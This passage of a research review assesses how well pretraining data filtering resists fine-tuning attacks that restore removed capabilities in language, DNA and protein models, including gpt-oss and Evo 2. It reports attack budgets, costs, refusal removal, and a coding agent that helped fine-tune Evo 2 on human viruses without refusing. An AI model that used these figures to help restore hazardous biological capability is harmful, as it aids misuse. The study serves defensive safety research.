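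Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. They repeated each attack three times but changed only the order of the medical papers, so the repeats don't measure how much the result depends on chance in pretraining. This matters because the count for suppression rose unevenly, growing 1.2-fold from the first model size to the second, 3.4-fold to the third and 1.3-fold to the fourth.

The whole trend is less likely to be luck because a second set of models showed a similar rise. Suppression in these models began after 60% of pretraining, and restoring the capability took 0.47, 0.79 and 1.83 million tokens at the three smaller sizes. That is roughly a fourfold increase, as in the main series over the same range. Starting late gave more resistance at each size but did more harm to biology performance. At 521 million parameters, suppressing from the beginning gave about 85% as much resistance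 as starting late, with noticeably less harm.

### The same counts as a share of pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest model saw about 2.3 billion tokens and the largest about 20.6 billion. Dividing the counts by these totals gives the measure that Rathi and Radford plotted. The table shows the attack tokens needed for every million tokens of pretraining:

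| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 58 | 71 | 75 | 173 |
| 224 million | 27 | 40 | 38 | 105 |
| 521 million | 12 | 17 | 15 | 152 |
| 1.03 billion | 5 | 11 | 7 | 101 |

Every method's share is lower at the largest model size than at the smallest, although suppression's rises between 224 and 521 million parameters. The number of tokens needed to undo suppression grew 5.4-fold across the series, while pretraining text grew 9.1-fold. A method can therefore take many more tokens to undo and still look weaker when plotted as a share of pretraining text. The token counts are the better guide to resistance, since an attacker who has the weights doesn't have to pay for pretraining.

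### What a model has regained at parity

The document-filtered model with 521 million parameters was no better at medical questions once it had matched the baseline on papers. Glarou and Jaggi found a gap for the other methods at this size too. The table shows how far the loss on correct answers was above the baseline's:

| Method | Tokens to parity on papers | Before the attack | At parity on papers |
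|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token removal | 0.18 million | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.16 million | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Filtering with suppression | 1.58 million | 5.33 | 2.32 |

Document filtering gave the same result at the two smaller sizes. The model with RMU recovered nearly to the level where filtering alone would have left it. The model with suppression improved but remained well short of the baseline.

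Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the two largest models to 8 million and 16 million tokens. The suppressed models remained worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones until the end. By then, the models trained with token removal did just as badly as the suppressed ones, and the gap between them had closed sooner at the larger size. At 1.03 billion parameters, suppression takes nine times as much text to undo as token removal when recovery is measured on papers, but its lead on questions is temporary.

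The 20-fold figure may also depend on the kind of attack. Suppression leaves some models with a loss on medical papers more than 11 above the baseline's, which is worse than guessing evenly among 100,000 possible tokens. The attacker has to reverse that before the model can learn anything useful, and an attack designed to do this first might need much less compute. Glarou and Jaggi searched widely over learning rates, but they used only ordinary fine-tuning on medical papers and say they did not test other kinds of tampering exhaustively.

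### From a tenth of a million tokens to more than 305 million

Other experiments give very different numbers for the same basic defence. Shilov and colleagues needed 85 million tokens to restore biology after weak filtering, and 92 million after strict filtering or masking. O'Brien and colleagues had not reached the baseline after 305 million. The designs differ in what the baseline had read and in how the researchers decided that the capability was back:

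| Study | What the baseline had read on the subject | Attack text | Test | Document filtering compared with post-hoc unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Educational web pages | Research papers | Loss on papers | 1.5 times as many tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Educational web pages | Research papers | Loss on papers | Not tested on a model that had learned medicine |
| Shilov and colleagues | Wikipedia articles | Wikipedia articles | Loss on Wikipedia articles | 6.5 to 7 times |
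| O'Brien and colleagues | Web pages and some papers | Research papers | Questions | More than 10 times |

Differences between the attacks explain part of the spread. At about 250 million parameters, the Wikipedia attack needed roughly 700 times as many tokens to undo weak filtering as Glarou and Jaggi needed to undo document filtering. But the Wikipedia attack also needed 13 million tokens to undo RMU in a model that had learned biology normally, about 75 times what Glarou and Jaggi needed for their model with RMU. That is a lot for a model that still has the knowledge, so the attack was probably inefficient. Its steps were about six times larger, half of its text was on other subjects (which the token count excludes), and its learning rate may not have been the fastest. If RMU is a fair basis for comparison, this inefficiency accounts for a factor of about 75 in the 700-fold difference,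 leaving a factor of about nine.

That remaining factor probably comes from the style of research papers. Rathi and Radford used baselines that had learned medicine mainly from web pages, as did Glarou and Jaggi, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how papers are written.

A hypothetical example shows how this can produce parity. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 3.0 on medical papers and the filtered model 3.2, and that adapting to the style of the papers lowers either model's loss by 0.3. After a few steps of fine-tuning, the filtered model's loss is 2.9, below the baseline's 3.0, although it still has less medical knowledge. Fine-tuning the baseline on the same papers would lower its loss to 2.7, leaving the original gap of 0.2.

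The actual gap before the attack was about that size. The document-filtered models were 0.23 above the baseline on medical papers at 521 million parameters and 0.21 above it at 1.03 billion. Learning the style of the text could close a gap that small. Token removal and suppression open wider gaps, and they also took longer to undo.

We can estimate from the classifier's precision and recall that roughly 9% of the training text was medical, so the largest baseline would have read nearly 2 billion tokens about medicine. A filtered model is unlikely to have learned as much from 0.1 million tokens in two or three steps, and its results on the medical questions also suggest that it didn't.

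The comparison with post-hoc unlearning adds some support, because it partly cancels out differences in how efficient the attacks were. Document filtering had an advantage of only 1.5 where style could help the attacker, 6.5 to 7 where the baseline already knew the style, and more than 10 where the test used questions. Model size doesn't explain the gap between the first two figures. Rathi and Radford found that the advantage grows with size, so the 1.5 would presumably have been no higher at the size of the Wikipedia models. The subjects, filters and unlearning settings also differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

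The conclusion that style drives the fast recovery is an inference, because none of these researchers separated style from knowledge in the attack itself. Another explanation is that medicine is unusually easy to recover from the text that remains after filtering. Both pairs used a definition of medicine that excludes public health, psychiatry, psychology, pregnancy and health policy. A strict filter probably removes some of that text anyway, but a filtered model may still have read a good deal about illness and treatment. This would help explain a small starting gap, though it fits less well with the lack of progress on medical questions.

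O'Brien and colleagues' study probably differs mainly in its test. Their attacker took 10,000 steps of about 30,000 tokens each, so neither the number nor the size of the steps limited the attack. They counted correct answers, a score that a model can't improve much by learning what papers look like. If Glarou and Jaggi had defined parity by medical answers, their counts for document filtering would have been higher than 0.1 million tokens, possibly many times higher. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models might have caught up early in the attack if the test had been the loss on papers.

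### Whether the fixed-budget result and the flat result conflict

Two results appear to conflict. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model with 800 million parameters on half a million tokens for up to 200 passes, and this closed only 17% of the gap to the baseline. Glarou and Jaggi closed the whole gap in a slightly larger model with a single pass over a fifth as much text.

The disagreement would remain if the two experiments swapped measures. With a fixed budget of 100,000 tokens, Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model would be about level with its baseline and the smaller ones slightly short of theirs, so the largest would still look the least resistant. With 500,000 tokens, all four would have passed parity. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, the smallest filtered model reached parity within the budget and the larger ones did not. The number of tokens needed to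 reach parity therefore also rose from the smallest model to the next, though nobody knows how it changed among the larger models.

The text is the more likely cause. All the models that Roland and colleagues compared had already been trained on ordinary research papers, so the attacker could gain little from style and had to match the baseline's knowledge of the subject. In the medical attacks, by contrast, a few steps of training to adapt the model to papers were enough to reach the target.

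If that is right, both trends can be correct. Larger models generally learn more from the same fine-tuning text, so they should also pick up the style of papers sooner. That would make the count for document filtering drift down with size, as it did, even if medical knowledge itself did not get easier to restore. The flat result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that larger filtered models resist recovery more strongly.

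The claim may still be false, because the attacker's shrinking share of the text could explain much of the trend Roland and colleagues found. The medical experiments also show that resistance can seem to disappear when the attacker uses a different kind of text or the researcher chooses a different target. Developers who want to know how long a filtered model will resist fine-tuning don't yet have measurements of how many tokens it takes to restore knowledge of a subject at several model sizes.

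Two experiments would help. Glarou and Jaggi could fine-tune their unfiltered baselines on the same medical papers and measure how long the filtered models take to match those baselines. Roland and colleagues could give their attacker more distinct text until each model reaches parity. Neither experiment would need new pretraining, because both teams already have the models.

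## What released models show

Released models have the filters and sizes used in practice, and attackers with realistic budgets have tested some of them. But developers who filter training data rarely pretrain an unfiltered version of the same model for comparison, so it is usually unclear what level of capability an attacker would have to restore to undo the filtering completely.

### gpt-oss and a seven-figure attack

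OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. OpenAI had filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, using a filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before its release. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of giving the model text to predict. For biology, they also let the model search the web.

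The attacked model beat o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged even the attacked model below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This judgement contributed to the decision to release the original model.

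The study is useful for that decision, but it provides little evidence of how well filtering resists fine-tuning, because the attacker never trained on the removed text. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training on the filtered documents might have raised the scores further. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing requests and to its use of a web browser. A browser can add missing facts to the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues had found that filtered models could use facts supplied this way.

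The attacked model's limited scores aren't evidence that the filter worked either. The same kind of attack barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, a subject for which the paper describes no special filtering. The model mostly failed at hacking for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early. Similar problems might have limited its biology scores even without a filter.

The closest comparison to an unfiltered gpt-oss was o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that did about as well on general tests and whose biology training text had not been halved in the same way. Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but gpt-oss did about as well. They suggest that training gpt-oss on more biology text might therefore bring an attacker few quick gains.

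That conclusion is weakly supported. The comparison is about halving ordinary biology text, and the paper doesn't say whether o4-mini's data had also gone through the hazard filter. Halving a large collection is a much smaller change than removing nearly all the text on a rare subject, and should have little effect anyway. Bethune and colleagues' scaling law for fine-tuning on medical papers predicts that halving the text raises the reducible loss by less than 4%.

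### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a DNA model that predicts the next letter of a genetic sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token. Its developers trained it on 9 trillion letters, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes humans, other animals and plants) but kept those of bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria.

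The filter worked as intended before any attack. Arc Institute, the organisation behind the model, reports in its retrospective *Evo 2* that the model was worse at predicting human viruses, and that its attempts to generate the proteins of dangerous viruses were "effectively random". The institute adds that more capable versions will need further safety work.

Late in 2025, two groups tried to restore what the filter had removed, both using the version with 7 billion parameters. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on the genomes of about a hundred viruses that infect humans and tested it on 12 others. In March 2026, an AI engineer with no background in biology repeated the experiment over a weekend with help from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute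 and Black, puts the cost at about $760 and reports that the agent never refused. Black worked on both studies, so the second was not a fully independent check.

The studies report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so guessing at random gives a perplexity of 4. The table shows the medians:

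| Study | Viruses used in fine-tuning: before | after | Held-out viruses: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | 3.84 | 2.16 | 3.83 | 3.55 |
| Righetti and colleagues | 3.61 | 2.44 | 3.60 | 3.09 |

Before fine-tuning, the model was barely better than guessing. Afterwards it predicted the viruses it had trained on much better, but much of that improvement must be memorisation. In the first study, the loss fell by 0.58 on those viruses but only 0.08 on the held-out ones. About a third of the held-out gain also appeared in a control model fine-tuned on bacteriophages, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The held-out gain in the second study was larger, but it was not statistically significant either. With so few held-out viruses, either study could have missed a real effect.

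Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could tell which mutations help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, the original and the control scored at chance, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. They reasonably conclude that leaving data out is unlikely to be fully robust, though the attack restored only a small part of a useful ability. Righetti and colleagues think the fine-tuned model adds little risk because better public models already exist. They are more worried that the same safeguard will be as easy to remove from a more capable model.

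### How far the recovery spreads

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examines how closely the attacker's data has to match the target. The researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on some viruses in a group and tested it on others. When they held out a species but trained on others from the same genus, less than an hour of training on one high-end processor lowered the model's perplexity on that species to its level on harmless DNA from its original training data. When they held out a whole genus, much longer training lowered perplexity by about 20% in one family and had no significant effect in another.

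Related viruses share much of their sequence, unlike the unrelated facts in Deeb and Roger's unlearning tests, so Evo 2 could have learned about a held-out species directly from its relatives. The quick recovery shows that an attacker needs only a sample of the removed domain, provided it includes close relatives of the target. It doesn't show that the filter had left hidden knowledge behind.

A longer attack, of about 29 processor-hours, improved Evo 2's ability to predict how mutations affect viruses. The correlation between its rankings and laboratory measurements rose from 0.03 to 0.16, close to that of ESM-2, a protein model trained without such a filter. Wei and colleagues used ESM-2 for comparison because an unfiltered version of Evo 2 was not available. But ESM-2 is a low bar, because it predicts viral proteins poorly compared with other protein models.

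Wei and colleagues also got a correlation of about 0.16 without fine-tuning Evo 2, using a probe, a simple formula fitted to predict the effect of a mutation from the model's activations. They take this as a sign that the knowledge was already in the model despite the filter. However, part of the correlation came from the measurements used to fit the probe. The same procedure gave about 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not built for DNA. Evo 2's advantage over Llama could come from general knowledge of genetics that also applies to viruses.

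Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are modest and that the model is not easy to exploit. They claim only that developers shouldn't rely on filtering alone.

### Protein models with unfiltered twins

Neither group had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't say what share of the lost ability had come back. Neither tried the versions with 1 billion or 40 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* addresses both limitations for a related kind of model. The researchers trained new models with the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins until they matched the unfiltered models of the same size.

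The starting gap grew with size, as it had in Rathi and Radford's language models. The effort needed to close it also grew. The table gives the computation needed to match the twin's loss on one large group of viral proteins, mostly from bacteriophages, in units of 10¹⁸ operations. The token counts are rough conversions from those figures and the training details:

| Parameters | Computation to parity | Tokens to parity |
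|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.13 billion |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | 0.3 to 0.4 billion |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | 0.9 to 1.1 billion |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | 0.8 to 1.3 billion |

This kind of measurement is missing for language models, and it has clear advantages over the earlier experiments. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger baselines had not seen more viral proteins than the smaller ones. This rules out the attacker's shrinking share of the text as an explanation for the trend, though it could explain much of the trend Roland and colleagues found. The attack also used the same kind of data as the baseline trained on, so the filtered models couldn't catch up just by learning a new style.

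Larger models needed more tokens to recover, though the researchers had expected them to need fewer. They improved faster with each step, but not by enough to make up for starting much further behind. These are the two competing effects in the theory of resistance.

However, the token counts for the two largest models overlap, so the number of tokens may have stopped rising at around 650 million parameters. The computation kept rising because larger models need more computation per token. The researchers trained each model only once. They tested the attacked models only at intervals, so the results are ranges.

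The computation needed for recovery also depends on the group of proteins. At 650 million parameters, recovering performance on proteins from viruses classed as pathogens of concern took less than half as much computation as for the group in the table. The model had already caught up on influenza A and on other viruses that infect humans by the first test.

The researchers say their result contradicts Rathi and Radford's, because the share of pretraining needed for recovery rose with model size instead of falling. Most of this disagreement may come from the total pretraining that the share is measured against, which grew with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiment but stayed the same for the protein models.

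Another of their experiments is relevant to whether filtered models can appear to catch up without learning the removed subject. The researchers fine-tuned a filtered model with 3 billion parameters to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to its unfiltered twin. But the twin also improved when they fine-tuned it on the same data. It stayed 0.091 ahead, so the gap between the two models was only about a fifth smaller than before fine-tuning.

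This supports the suspicion that Glarou and Jaggi's filtered language models matched unfiltered ones on medical papers partly by adapting to the task. By contrast, a filtered protein model that had later trained on the removed viral proteins still matched its unfiltered counterpart after both were fine-tuned further, so it had actually regained what filtering had removed.

Even the most expensive recovery cost less than $80. The researchers suggest that cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. If the number of tokens stayed at about a billion, the cost would rise in proportion to model size, so recovery on a model 100 times larger would cost up to about $8,000. That might deter a hobbyist, but it is a small sum for an organised group.

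### From sequences to sentences

These results probably apply only partly to language models. Databases label protein sequences by the organism they come from, so a developer can remove nearly all the viral ones. Web text has no such labels, so a filter will miss some documents and many passing mentions of the topic.

Viral sequences also seem to be hard to infer from other data. In the protein models, removing one family of viruses had little effect on most others, and the models needed data from a family to predict it well. Similarly, only data on the subject itself helped with Barnett's invented biographies. Larger language models may infer more of a removed subject from related text, so their gap may grow more slowly with size than it does in protein models.

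Restoring a language model could cost more than restoring the protein model, because viral sequences are mostly public and ready to use, whereas good text on a hazardous subject may be expensive to assemble. The protein study's $80 figure covers only computing. The study is good evidence that resistance can rise with model size when measured by tokens to parity, but its prices are a poor guide to what an attacker would pay to restore a language model.

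### What developers disclose

Filtering is now common among large developers. Shilov and colleagues describe it as a growing practice and cite OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google as examples. But in 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that none of the companies that reported filtering for safety had described their methods. Stella Biderman, who worked on that study, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

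Some later disclosures are no more specific. In its 2026 entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic describes several methods of cleaning and filtering data only in general terms, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the company removed any hazardous subject or how much the model knows about it. Safety testing is also rare among biological models. Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that developers ran biosecurity tests before fewer than 2.5% of releases, with Evo 2 among the exceptions.

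Anthropic described its research more fully in August 2025, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models with and without that text. For the models they call medium-sized, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin over chance, with no significant loss on general tests. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, which limited how large an effect the test could show.

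The experiment also shows that a filter is hard to judge in advance. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at sorting sample documents the researchers had generated with a language model. But when they added it as a second stage to the filter, the trained model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the generated samples.

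None of these developer documents reports a recovery test at more than one model size. OpenAI describes attacks on gpt-oss-120b but not on the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work, although they already had pairs of filtered and unfiltered models, and fine-tuning those pairs would have taken far less compute than training them. Outside researchers don't have such pairs for gpt-oss or Evo 2.
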